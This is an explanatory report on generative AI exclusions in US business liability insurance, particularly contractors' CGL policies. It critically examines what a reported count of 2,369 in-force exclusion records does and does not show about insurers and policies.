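# Generative AI Exclusions in US Business Insurance and the August 2026 Count of 2,369

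## What does a contractor's liability insurance cover?

In August 2026 the trade publication Insurance Business published Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, an article on insurance exclusions for generative AI, software that produces text, images or designs on request. The article reports that Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance producer and marketplace, found 4,078 records of these exclusions in insurers' filings with state regulators, 2,369 of them in force. Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-licensed insurer that would restore the cover contractors lose.

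An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, so its effect depends on what the policy would otherwise pay for. The most important policy for a contractor is commercial general liability (CGL), the standard US business policy that pays for injury or damage the business causes to others and for the business's legal defence.

### Injury, damage and lawsuits

In the 1970s a masonry contractor called Stone-E-Brick put stucco on the outside of Calvin and Janice Weedo's house, and the stucco cracked. The dispute over whether the contractor's insurer should pay led to *Weedo v. Stone-E-Brick, Inc* (1979), in which the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained unusually plainly what a contractor's liability cover is for. Suppose a similar stucco firm buys a CGL policy today, on the standard form CG 00 01.

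The first main part of the policy, Coverage A, pays damages that the firm legally owes for bodily injury or property damage. According to InsuranceXDate, a reference site on insurance forms, an "occurrence" (roughly, an accident) must cause the harm, the harm must happen during the policy period, and the firm must not have known of it before the policy began. For example, if a worker drops a bucket from the scaffold, Coverage A pays for the injury to a passer-by or the damage to a parked car.

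Much of a contractor's risk comes after a job is finished. Completed operations insurance covers injury or damage that the contractor's work causes after that point. The New Jersey court gave the example of stucco that peels off a wall and falls, which might give a neighbour "a scratched arm or a fatal blow to the skull". The contractor cannot know which will happen, so it pays an insurer to take on that risk.

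With this type of insurance, the policy in effect when the harm happens applies, even if the claim arrives years later. If stucco applied in 2024 falls on someone in 2027, the claim falls under the 2027 policy, including any exclusions the insurer has added since the work was done.

Coverage B deals with personal and advertising injury, which is a list of named wrongs and has little to do with falling objects. The list includes defamation, invasion of privacy by publication, wrongful eviction, and copying someone else's slogan in an advertisement. Our stucco firm might need it after publishing a brochure that falsely accuses a rival of building walls that leak. (There is also a Coverage C, which pays medical expenses for people hurt on the firm's premises or by its operations, whoever was at fault.)

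The insurer also has a duty to defend. When someone sues the firm over a kind of loss the policy covers, the insurer must provide and pay for the defence, and under the standard form it pays those costs on top of the policy limits. A small firm may value this as much as the promise to pay damages, since a lawsuit costs money even when the firm wins. If an exclusion clearly applies to a claim, the insurer doesn't have to defend the firm or pay damages.

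Limits cap what the insurer pays in damages. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that many US insurers use, including a package policy for small firms. Verisk's *ISO's Businessowners Policy ("BOP") Program* (2025) gives that policy's basic liability limit as $300,000 per occurrence, which the buyer can raise to as much as $2 million. An aggregate limit of twice the per-occurrence limit caps the total, and a separate aggregate limit of the same size applies to completed operations. With a $1 million per-occurrence limit, the stucco firm has at most $2 million for all the completed-work claims under one policy. If three of its walls shed stucco in a year and each accident costs $900,000, the insurer pays the first two in full and $200,000 of the third, and the firm owes the other $700,000.

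### What the policy never paid for

Nobody was hurt, but the Weedos had to remove the stucco from their house and replace it with a proper material, and they sued Stone-E-Brick for the cost. The contractor asked its insurer to defend the suit and pay the claim, but the insurer refused. A lower appeal court sided with the contractor, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

It reasoned that a contractor can control the quality of its own work, so the cost of redoing a bad job is a business expense, whereas accidental injury to people or damage to other property exposes the contractor to "almost limitless liabilities". The policy made this distinction through two exclusions, one for damage to the contractor's own products and one for damage to its own work. It can therefore cover a neighbour's head injury caused by bad stucco, but not the cost of the new wall.

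The line is less clear than it was in 1979. ISO's later wording still excludes the contractor's own work, except where a subcontractor did it, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered that exception in *Cypress Point* (2016). The law firm Riker Danzig reads the decision to mean that, under the newer forms, insurers in New Jersey can no longer refuse to cover a developer or general contractor on the ground that faulty workmanship is not "property damage" caused by an "occurrence". They can still rely on the business-risk exclusions where those apply. A general contractor may therefore be covered for a subcontractor's bad stucco even though the stucco firm itself would not be.

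The other large gap is purely financial loss. The *Weedo* court adopted a legal scholar's description of the insurance as covering physical damage to others, not a customer's economic loss when the work is not what the customer bargained for. If the stucco firm finishes a shop front badly and the owner spends more than planned to fix it, Coverage A does not pay. It also does not pay if the firm bids too low and loses money on the job, because that loss is not a liability to anyone.

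Rosanes cites a 2026 ServiceTitan survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders, in which cost estimating was the most common use of AI among contractors, at 24%, followed by bid management at 22%. Most estimating mistakes cause financial loss but no injury. A CGL policy would not have paid for those even before the AI exclusions existed, so the exclusions matter only when a mistake leads to an injury, property damage or one of the wrongs listed under Coverage B.

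The standard form's other exclusions include pollution, most vehicle accidents, injuries to the firm's own employees, and harm the firm expected or intended. Contractors buy separate auto and workers' compensation policies to cover vehicle accidents and employee injuries.

### The other policies in the count

Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 concern kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. CGL is one of five.

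Umbrella and excess policies provide additional limits for claims that exceed those of the CGL policy. An excess policy generally follows the terms of the policy beneath it, while an umbrella may also cover some claims that the lower policy does not. If both layers contain the same exclusion, the additional limits do not cover the excluded claims. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* describes ISO's recent umbrella revisions as based partly on changes to its general liability forms.

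A commercial package policy combines two or more kinds of cover, typically property and general liability, in one contract. The businessowners policy is a ready-made package of the same two covers for smaller firms. Under ISO's rules, a contractor qualifies for it only if its annual payroll is no more than $300,000, it does no exterior work above three storeys, and its subcontracted work costs no more than 10% of its gross sales. Verisk expected to file a revision of this policy, with an optional exclusion for generative AI, in the second half of 2026.

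Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, also called professional liability insurance, pays for a client's losses from mistakes in professional work such as design or advice. It can cover the purely financial losses that a CGL policy leaves out, so it is the natural policy to check when a faulty calculation costs a client money. A contractor that only builds to other people's drawings may never have bought it.

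### Endorsements and the spread of standard wording

Insurers usually change a CGL policy by attaching pages, called endorsements, rather than rewriting it. The finished policy consists of the standard form, a declarations page with the customer's details, a set of common conditions, and any endorsements (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). ISO prints a warning at the top of its endorsements. For example, *Additional Insured* (2012), which extends a contractor's cover to a project owner, begins "This endorsement changes the policy. Please read it carefully."

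Unlike that endorsement, which adds coverage, many others remove it. For example, ISO's latest revision of its general liability forms includes two endorsements that exclude a synthetic stucco system known as EIFS, except for drainable EIFS that is not installed over wood. Wording that restores part of what an exclusion removes is called a carve-back. A claim that falls within a carve-back must still be for injury or damage that the policy covers because, as the *Weedo* court put it, "exclusion clauses subtract from coverage rather than grant it".

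Generative AI exclusions are added to a policy in the same way. According to Verisk's summary, published in Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest ISO version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that this endorsement is optional, so each insurer decides whether to use it.

History partly explains why an optional page would spread so widely. Before 1940 each insurer wrote its own liability wording, and PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2016) describes the confusion this caused among agents and brokers. ISO started in 1971 as a not-for-profit association of insurance companies and now belongs to Verisk, a listed data company. Verisk's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, says its clients in 2025 included all 100 of the largest US property and casualty insurers.

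ISO's forms are also convenient. Insurers can take them "off the shelf", in the words of Verisk's *ISO's Policy Forms* (2019), and can authorise ISO to submit them to regulators on their behalf. An insurer that wants to exclude a new risk therefore does not have to draft the clause or, in many cases, handle the filing. According to Verisk's annual report, years of litigation have also settled what its standard language means, which saves money on disputes. That advantage is weaker for the AI exclusions because ISO published them only in July 2025.

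CGL policies are not all alike. Sousa (2022), in *Debunking the Standardized Nature of Insurance Policies*, argues that wording varies widely between insurers. A guide for contractors from Sonoma County, California, *Miscellaneous Concepts and Insurance Terminology*, notes that some insurers use ISO forms as published, some modify them and some write their own. ISO's text is a good guide to what a typical exclusion looks like, but a particular contractor's policy may be worded differently.

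Construction contracts commonly ask for a CGL policy on form CG 00 01 "or equivalent", and a contractor can meet that request with a policy whose endorsements have removed much of the coverage. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that many owners and public agencies still assume such a policy gives broad protection.

### Admitted and surplus lines insurers

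The August report found no *admitted* product to replace the lost cover. An admitted insurer is licensed by the state, which regulates its forms and rates. Surplus lines insurers are non-admitted and may cover risks the admitted market declines. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, says they are generally free of rate and form regulation. This lets them write cover for new or unusual risks quickly, but a count of form filings will miss most of their exclusions.

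Surplus lines premiums totaled $131 billion in 2024, about 12% of all US property and casualty insurance, according to NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025). Before placing a policy in this market, a licensed broker must search the admitted market. The usual standard is refusals from three admitted insurers, according to *What is Surplus Lines* by WSIA, the surplus lines trade association. The broker must then tell the customer in writing that no guaranty fund backs the policy.

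A state guaranty fund pays claims when an admitted insurer becomes insolvent, using money from the other admitted insurers. The typical cap is $300,000 a claim, though some states go to $500,000 or $1 million and Michigan to about $5 million, according to a brochure from the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF, 2023). Arizona's fund covers CGL and professional liability policies, and the Arizona Department of Insurance gives the maximum as $300,000 or the policy limit, whichever is less. Under a $300,000 cap, a contractor with an insolvent insurer could still owe most of a $1 million judgment.

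It is debatable how much protection a contractor loses by going without a guaranty fund. WSIA represents the sellers, but it cites the rating agency AM Best for 14 years without a surplus lines insolvency. A guaranty fund also pays only when an insurer cannot, so it would not cover a claim that the policy excluded.

### Silent AI

The edition of CG 00 01 that most insurers still use dates from April 2013. ISO has revised it, but in most of the states that PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists, the changes apply only to policies from April 1, 2027. The 2013 form has no exclusion for AI because its drafters weren't considering chatbots at the time.

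"Silent AI" means cover for AI-related losses under policies that do not mention AI. Suppose the stucco firm asks a chatbot how far apart to set its fixings, follows a wrong answer, and the wall later falls on a car. The old form covers accidental damage to someone's property during the policy period, and no exclusion mentions where the measurement came from, so on an ordinary reading the insurer pays. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), in *AI Risk*, argue that AI is "just another cause of loss" and that a CGL policy should cover the resulting injury or damage unless the insurer has specifically excluded it. They are lawyers at a firm that represents policyholders, and they dislike the term "silent AI" because it makes ordinary cover sound like an oversight.

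Insurers have reason to see it differently, because they may owe money for a risk they never priced. The term is modeled on "silent cyber", the older name for losses from cyberattacks under policies that did not mention such attacks. The law firm Fenwick expects AI to follow a similar path, but faster and with less agreement among insurers about how to respond.

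## What does the figure of 2,369 count?

The figure of 2,369 comes from a search of state insurance filings. An admitted insurer that adds an AI exclusion to a policy that was silent on AI losses generally has to file the new wording in each state where it wants to use it.

### The numbers

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage's search, which ran through July 31, 2026, found 4,078 "state-level records" of generative AI exclusions in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. There had been none in mid-2025. ISO published six standard forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later. What the article calls "supporting filings" had peaked at 413 a month by February 2026.

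Of the 4,078 records, 2,369 (58%) were in force. A filing is in force once it has taken effect, which allows the insurer to use the form in that state but does not require it to.

The five kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly carry account for 3,955 of the records, or 97%. The other kinds account for 123, so at least 2,246 of the 2,369 records in force must concern those five. Bakeries and dental offices also buy general liability cover, often on the same standard form as contractors, so these figures don't show that insurers are singling out contractors.

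An even split would give each of the 50 jurisdictions about 82 records, 47 of them in force. The article gives no figures for individual states, so the real distribution could be very uneven. It warns that brokers can't use geography to work out which clients to worry about, since every state but Minnesota has at least one record. The warning is fair, but a single record could come from a small insurer with hardly any customers in the state.

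### Who did the counting

Trades Coverage is a website that helps contractors buy insurance. Switchboard Risk Technologies Inc. runs it and holds a producer's licence, which allows a business to sell insurance on behalf of insurers. According to Trades Coverage's *Get free contractor insurance quotes from 400+ carriers*, a contractor enters its trade, payroll, vehicles and past claims, and receives free quotes. The site offers general liability, workers' compensation, commercial auto, tools and equipment cover, surety bonds and umbrella policies. Trades Coverage does not write, price or issue any of these products or handle claims.

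Trades Coverage has a commercial interest in the subject. A contractor who worries about an exclusion may shop for another policy, and the company's site invites customers to compare exclusions along with limits and price. But it is also publicising unwelcome clauses from companies whose policies it helps to sell. Travelers and Chubb are among the insurers named on its front page, and both had filed AI exclusions by April, according to a follow-up article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). Trades Coverage also reported finding no admitted product that would fill the gap, which suggests that it wasn't trying to sell one.

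None of this is much reason to distrust the total. The bigger problem is that nobody can repeat the count, because the August article does not give the counting rules.

### What is one record?

The article never defines a "record". The natural guess is that it means one insurer adopting one exclusion in one state, but filings don't divide neatly into those units, and the choice of unit can change the total greatly.

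Suppose an insurance group with four insurance companies adopts two exclusion forms and uses both in two lines, CGL policies and commercial packages, in all 50 jurisdictions. How many records is that?

| If one record means... | Calculation | Records |
|---|---|---|
| one form in one jurisdiction | 2 × 50 | 100 |
| one form in one line, in one jurisdiction | 2 × 2 × 50 | 200 |
| one form for one company, in one jurisdiction | 2 × 4 × 50 | 400 |
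| one form in one line for one company, in one jurisdiction | 2 × 2 × 4 × 50 | 800 |

The group has made the same decision in every row. If it puts both forms into a single filing for all four companies, and a record means a filing, the total falls to 50. About 41 such groups would produce the 4,078 at 100 records each, or about five at 800 each. The published total is consistent with both, although they imply very different things about the insurance industry. A real group could also file more than two forms, since ISO published six.

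State rules also affect the number of filings. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation lets several companies share one filing if every form in it applies equally to all of them; otherwise, each company has to file separately. The Illinois Department of Insurance's checklist for umbrella and excess policies requires a separate filing from each company, even when the companies have the same owner. If the imaginary group wanted to exclude AI from its umbrella policies as well, it could make one filing in Oregon but would need four in Illinois. The count of filings would then be four times as high in Illinois, although contractors in both states would face the same exclusion from the same insurers.

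Trades Coverage may not have simply counted filings. The phrase "supporting filings" suggests that filings are separate from records and serve as evidence for them. The monthly figures weakly support this reading. The 4,078 records from August 2025 through July 2026 average 340 a month. If every record were one filing, the average month would have reached 82% of the busiest month's 413, which would be strangely steady for something that started from nothing. It seems more likely that one filing often supports several records, but without a definition this is a guess about the method.

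The status of the other 1,709 records is just as unclear, because the article gives only the number in force. Some may be waiting for a regulator's decision, and some may be approved but have a later start date. Insurers may have withdrawn others, or states may have rejected them.

If most of the 1,709 are waiting to take effect, the figure of 2,369 will soon be too low. If none of them will ever take effect, about 42% of the 4,078 records are filings that don't allow any insurer to use the exclusion. Oregon, for example, rejects an incomplete filing without reviewing it, and the insurer must then submit a new filing that refers to the old one. One exclusion could therefore have two records, only one of which ever takes effect. The article also does not say whether Trades Coverage removed duplicates of this kind. The figure of 2,369 is safer to quote than 4,078 because it counts only forms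 that insurers may use.

### What the filings leave out

The data come from SERFF, the electronic system through which insurers file forms and rates with most US states, and from I-File, Florida's own system.

Members of the public can search SERFF for free, one state at a time. Big I New York, an insurance agents' association, explains in *How to Search for Insurance Carrier Filings Using SERFF* that the web address ends in a state's two-letter abbreviation, which users can change to search another state. According to NAIC's *SERFF Filing Access*, the public search covers filings that the participating state "has marked available", so the results depend partly on the state. A national count built this way combines some fifty collections that different regulators have opened to different degrees.

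The largest omission from the count is the surplus lines market, where an insurer could exclude AI from every policy it sells without adding a record. Rosanes acknowledges this and thinks exclusions are probably more widespread there. That is plausible given how freely those insurers can change their wording, but the filing data cannot confirm it.

Some admitted business is probably missing as well. NAIC's *State-Specific Processes* lists kinds of insurance that particular states do not regulate through the filing system. The list includes commercial umbrella for Arizona and New Hampshire, and commercial excess and umbrella for Pennsylvania. An insurer in those states could presumably add an AI exclusion to a contractor's umbrella policy without filing it. Umbrella and excess cover is one of the five kinds of policy in the 3,955, so the gap affects the part of the count that contractors care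 about most.

The absence of records for Minnesota is probably not good news for contractors there. The state uses the same database, SERFF. The Minnesota Department of Commerce's *Property & Casualty Filing Instructions* require it for all filings, and NAIC runs a public search page for forms approved in the state.

A more likely explanation is that insurers there don't have to file most commercial forms. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Insurance Policies, Practices*, from the 1994 edition of the state's rules, exempts an insurer's commercial policy forms from filing and approval as long as they comply with state law. The Revisor's *Exemption from Certain Filing Requirements* (2014) still includes the exemption. If it still applies, an insurer can add an AI exclusion to a Minneapolis roofer's policy without filing the form. The state's insurance commissioner can request the form, and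 the insurer then has 30 days to provide it.

The 1994 text withholds the exemption from "rate service organizations", which would normally include ISO. So one might expect ISO's own filing of the standard forms to appear in Minnesota even if no insurer's did. Perhaps it is missing because Trades Coverage counted only insurers' filings, ISO had not filed there, or its filing was not public. Whatever the reason, the zero is weak evidence about what Minnesota policies contain.

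### From records to "thousands of CGL policies"

All these omissions could make the count too low as a count of exclusions. They do not make it a low estimate of the number of *policies*, because a record does not correspond to a fixed number of policies.

Suppose one insurer files ISO's broadest exclusion in Ohio and attaches it to all 20,000 of its CGL policies there, while a second insurer files the same form and never uses it. If a record means one form for one company in one state, each insurer would have one record in force, and the total of 2,369 would count both records equally.

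Nobody can work out the number of insurers from the figure either, because the hypothetical group above could account for anywhere from 50 to 800 records by itself. The same is true of the number of contractors who have lost cover. One contractor may hold both a CGL and an umbrella policy with the exclusion, and many of the other affected customers may have nothing to do with construction.

The filings do show that insurers are preparing. Insurers went from no records to thousands in about a year, and filing takes some effort, so presumably many of them want at least the option of excluding generative AI. In July the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) quoted a commentator named McMullin, who called the filings part of an "industry-wide reaction to the explosion of AI" and thought insurers would probably start using the forms soon. The article adds that the extent of their use may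 stay unknown at least until policies come up for renewal.

Insurance Business was less careful in September, when it claimed in the headline of Rosanes's follow-up article that ISO's exclusion "is already on thousands of CGL policies". The only supporting figure of that size was the same 2,369, which Rosanes correctly described in the article as exclusion records in force.

The headline describes the records as policies and labels them all CGL, although the count includes umbrella, package, businessowners and errors and omissions filings. It also attributes them all to ISO, but the August article doesn't separate ISO's forms from any that insurers drafted themselves. The line beneath the headline makes a weaker claim, that businesses using generative AI "may now carry" gaps in their cover.

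The headline could still be true. One large insurer attaching the form to its ordinary renewals would make it true, and "thousands" might then be far too low. But showing this would require evidence about policies actually issued, which the count does not provide.

The two articles also differ on when ISO's wording could have reached a customer. The August article warns that any policy renewed since August 2025 may carry an ISO form or an insurer's own equivalent. The September article says insurers could first attach ISO's broadest form in January 2026, which matches the edition date at the end of the form's number, CG 40 47 01 26. If the September article is right, a contractor who renewed in October 2025 probably does not have ISO's exclusion yet, though the policy might contain one that the insurer wrote.

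## How many policies carry the exclusions?

Nobody has published a count of the policies that carry a generative AI exclusion. Filings are public because insurers must submit them to regulators, but policies are private contracts, and insurers have no duty to publish the endorsements they attach. Outsiders can therefore see that an insurer has filed an exclusion but can't tell which policies carry it.

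### From ISO to one contractor

Insurers had asked for a way to handle the new risk from generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", the national association of independent insurance agents. In response, ISO's staff wrote CG 40 47, the broadest of ISO's generative AI exclusions, and ISO filed it with the states.

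An insurer can adopt ISO's generative AI exclusion as written, or write and file its own. If it lets ISO file on its behalf, it might gain the right to use the form without making a filing under its own name, so a count of insurers' filings could miss it.

The state then reviews the form, broadly under one of two systems. Under prior approval, the insurer must wait for the regulator to approve the form before using it. Under file-and-use, the insurer can start using the form once it has filed it, although the regulator may still reject it. The details vary by state and by kind of insurance, and people in the industry use the terms loosely. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes file-and-use as a rule under which a form counts as approved if the state doesn't reject it within a set time. That deadline gives insurers a reason to file early, because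 the set time begins when they file.

A regulator who dislikes something in a filing usually sends the insurer an objection, which may be a question or a demand for different wording. Some objections are hard to predict. Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, describes "desk rules", which are regulators' own interpretations and positions. Regulators usually don't publish these rules, and insurers learn them through experience.

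*Regulator Objections Quantified* (Hemenway, 2026) reports an analysis by the company ZestyAI of 20,183 approved filings from the 12 months to May 8, 2026. Regulators had raised at least one objection to about 44% of them, which added a median of 38 days. California and New York were the slowest states overall, and Wisconsin was the fastest. These filings were about prices for home, auto and commercial property insurance, so they are only a rough guide to how long a liability exclusion takes.

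Once the form is in force, the underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, chooses which policies carry it. The underwriter could attach CG 40 47 to every contractor's policy, only to those of contractors who use AI for design work, or to none. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" and says insurers may keep it for high-risk customers or until a legal problem arises that it might help solve.

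Insurers generally change a policy's terms when it renews, so even an insurer that wants the exclusion on every policy can't add it to all of them at once. Suppose that on January 1, 2026, an insurer began attaching the form to every policy it renewed. If its policies last a year and their renewal dates are spread evenly, the form would have reached about seven in twelve customers by July 31, when Trades Coverage's count ended.

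### Filing without using

An insurer might file an exclusion it never uses, because waiting until it needs one could mean selling policies without it for months. Insurers also tend to file exclusions in batches, according to Big "I", so they may file a generative AI form along with several others as part of a general cleanup of policy language.

The clearest example is AIG, which obtained regulators' permission to use an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. As long as it doesn't use the exclusion, AIG can add to a count of filings without adding to the number of policies that carry the exclusion.

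CSIS says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It names eight of them: AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax Financial. The total is more useful than the 2,369 for judging how widely the idea has spread, because it counts insurers rather than paperwork. It doesn't show how many of those insurers have used the forms.

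A listed insurer's exclusion may also have little to do with general liability. The absolute AI exclusion Berkley is known for in this debate applies to directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A contractor could find it on an errors and omissions policy but is unlikely to find it on a commercial general liability policy.

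### The Insuraviews data

The most detailed public figures on regulators' decisions come from Insuraviews, a company that turns insurance filings into searchable data. It analysed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed from January 1 to April 21, 2026, and presented the results in a webinar, which Big "I" summarised. About 38% of the forms were exclusions of some kind, roughly twice as many as extended coverage.

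About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies. The presenters took this to mean that insurers were "protecting their top-layer exposures first", and expected the policies underneath to follow. If they are right, a contractor with a $1 million commercial general liability policy and a $5 million umbrella might for now have $1 million of coverage for an AI-related injury instead of $6 million.

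The presenters' other figures make this reading less convincing. They also broke down exclusions of *every* kind by type of policy:

| Type of policy | Exclusions filed, all subjects | Share of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial umbrella and excess | 5,498 | 40% |
| Commercial general liability | 2,389 | 17% |
| Other liability | 2,156 | 16% |
| Commercial package and businessowners | 1,487 | 11% |
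| Six other types, from commercial auto to homeowners | 2,328 | 17% |

Umbrella and excess policies also account for about 40% of all the exclusions, so insurers don't seem to be treating AI differently in those lines. More than half of the new human trafficking exclusions, for example, were for umbrella and excess policies. Insurers may protect the upper layers first as a general habit.

The table's figure of 2,389 for general liability is not comparable to Trades Coverage's 2,369, although the numbers are close and both come from recent filings of exclusions. The 2,389 covers exclusions on any subject, including war, cyberattacks and PFAS (long-lasting "forever chemicals"), in one line of insurance over less than four months. Big "I" gives percentages of the generative AI exclusions in the data but not their number, so its figures can't be used to check Trades Coverage's total.

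Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and two of them, Liberty Mutual and AXA, made almost 28%. Neither is among the eight companies that CSIS names, which suggests that the lists in circulation are far from complete. The presenters thought the concentration pointed to "coordinated form development and ISO influence". ISO's influence is probably enough to explain it, because insurers that start from the same published text, and can first use it on the same date, will make similar filings at about the same time without consulting each other.

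The Trades Coverage count does not show whether its thousands of records come from many insurers or from a few large groups. The concentration in Insuraviews' figures suggests a few large groups, at least for the early months of 2026.

### How regulators responded

Regulators had approved over 41% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data and disapproved less than 1%. The presenters said new kinds of exclusion usually meet much more resistance. They concluded that regulators see the generative AI exclusions as an ordinary tool for managing risk rather than as a cut in coverage.

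The presenters gave four reasons for the rejections:

- The exclusion was too broad.
- It defined generative AI badly or not at all.
- It removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer, which regulators often regard as overreach.
- It conflicted with the state's new laws on AI.

An insurer can fix the first two by rewriting the form, and copying ISO's wording would at least supply a definition.

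The low rejection rate probably understates how much regulators intervened. When a regulator objects, the insurer can avoid a formal disapproval by changing the wording or withdrawing the filing. Finding out how often insurers did this with AI exclusions would require reading the correspondence in each filing. The presenters did not rule out that regulators will demand more specific language later.

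A regulator's refusal seems unlikely to explain why Trades Coverage found no record in Minnesota. If filings were split evenly, each state would have about 2% of them, so Minnesota refusing its whole share would alone have pushed the national refusal rate above 1%. Trades Coverage's total also includes records that were not in force, so a refused filing might well have appeared in it. The better explanation is still that Minnesota exempts most commercial policy forms from filing.

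### Why one approval rate is 41% and another is 80%

A much higher approval rate has circulated since the spring. It comes from *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, an exclusive that the technology news site The Information published on April 23, 2026. According to CSIS, the article reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests "from subsidiaries of large insurers" to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* identifies the insurers as Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers and the policies as general liability, and reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

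People have repeated the figure less precisely over time. It originally described a few very large companies with experienced filing departments, but the CSIS paper says in its list of key judgments that regulators approved more than 80% of "carrier requests", which sounds like the whole industry.

That difference in who filed is one possible reason for the gap between 80% and 41%, and timing is another. Insuraviews looked only at forms filed from January 1 to April 21, so some were just days old when it stopped, and regulators had not had time to decide on them. Insurers had been filing ISO's exclusions since August 2025. If The Information's figure includes filings from that autumn, regulators had months longer to decide on those.

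How undecided filings are counted could matter even more. In the Insuraviews data, about 58% of the filings were neither approved nor disapproved. Some were presumably waiting for a decision, and others may have been in states where a form can take effect without formal approval. Excluding all of these filings raises the approval rate from 41% to about 98%. The 80% figure falls between the two, and neither CSIS nor PYMNTS explains what happened to the other 20% of requests.

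So the two rates don't contradict each other, and neither is a good measure of how strict regulators are. The later figure from Trades Coverage fits the same picture. By July 31, 58% of its records were in force, which is about what one would expect if many of the filings that were undecided in April simply needed more time. (Trades Coverage and Insuraviews may not count in the same units, so the comparison is loose.)

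ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, and PYMNTS repeats a law firm's estimate of 82%. These figures measure how common ISO's wording is in general, not how many policies exclude generative AI. A policy can use ISO's standard liability form without any of ISO's optional AI endorsements, and no policy on that form had them before January 2026.

### Evidence from the policies themselves

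Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. He reported a high degree of interest among insurers but added that any new endorsement attracts it.

Two months later, the research organisation RAND noted that it, too, had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's generative AI exclusions. Its researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson studied insurers' filings, lawsuits, AI incidents and state laws for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 16. Hinton (2026) summarises their findings in *RAND Read The Filings*. RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and those whose policies do neither, and the last group was the largest.

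This is consistent with Trades Coverage's thousands of records, because a few dozen insurers could account for all of them while most of the industry did nothing.

RAND's method can misclassify insurers because it identified the excluding ones from their filings in the admitted market and assumed the rest were silent. AIG would count as an excluding insurer even if all its policies were still silent. An insurer that relied on ISO's filing might be counted as silent even if it attached CG 40 47 to every renewal. A surplus lines insurer can also exclude AI without a filing for RAND to find. The first error makes exclusions look more common than they are, the other two make them look rarer, and the filings don't show which effect is larger.

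The same company can also belong to more than one group. AXA is one of the two biggest filers of generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data, but since late 2024 its commercial insurance arm, AXA XL, has offered an endorsement that covers certain losses for firms developing their own AI. A customer therefore can't infer much about a particular policy from knowing that the insurer "excludes AI."

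Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that most companies don't know they have lost cover for AI. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it stands to gain if businesses and insurers take the problem seriously. The claim may be true of many firms, since few people read their endorsements, but showing that it is true of most would require a count of policies. CSIS was more cautious, and thought that policies then in effect mostly still covered AI and that the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions were normal.

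There are signs of resistance from the buyers' side. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A broker of Marsh's size can move a lot of business away from an insurer whose terms its clients dislike. A roofer with six employees has no such leverage and might get the exclusion at renewal, while a large builder negotiates it away.

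Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer who expected insurers to start using the forms soon, also told Insurance Journal why they might hesitate. A broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI, and some insurers may prefer to keep the risk and charge extra for it. In December, *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described the ISO endorsements as optional and insurers as deciding how much AI risk to keep.

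No one appears to have published a count based on a large sample of policies. Big brokers could produce one, since they hold copies of their clients' policies and could search them for three or four form numbers. Until someone does, any figure for the number of policies, or for the share of contractors affected, is a guess.

George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, made the boldest forecast in 2025, before the forms took effect. He told Big "I": "We believe that 95% of carriers will immediately employ these exclusions." Testudo was preparing to sell insurance for the losses that the exclusions leave uncovered, so the forecast also promoted its business. Verisk's staff, who had their own product to promote, also predicted rapid adoption but gave no number.

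The forecast looks wrong as it stands. Filings built up over months, AIG held back, and RAND still found most insurers silent in September 2026. A forecast about the share of policies, rather than the share of insurers, might hold up better. The companies known to have filed include some of the largest in the country, and if they attach the exclusions widely, the share of policies affected could be much higher than the share of insurers. That depends on what their underwriters do at each renewal, which the public can't see.

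## What do the exclusions say?

ISO wrote three short generative AI exclusions for its general liability forms, all with a January 2026 edition date, and PropertyCasualty360 reprints them. The broadest, CG 40 47, consists of one sentence that removes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from Coverage A, another that removes personal and advertising injury from Coverage B, and a definition.

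Suppose the stucco firm's insurer attaches CG 40 47 to its CGL policy. The firm could then lose coverage for the damage if a chatbot gives the wrong spacing for the fixings and the wall falls on a car. It could also lose coverage for a claim over a brochure in which a chatbot invented an accusation against a rival. The standard form applies Coverage A's exclusions to Coverage C, so the policy would not pay the medical expenses of anyone the wall hurt either.

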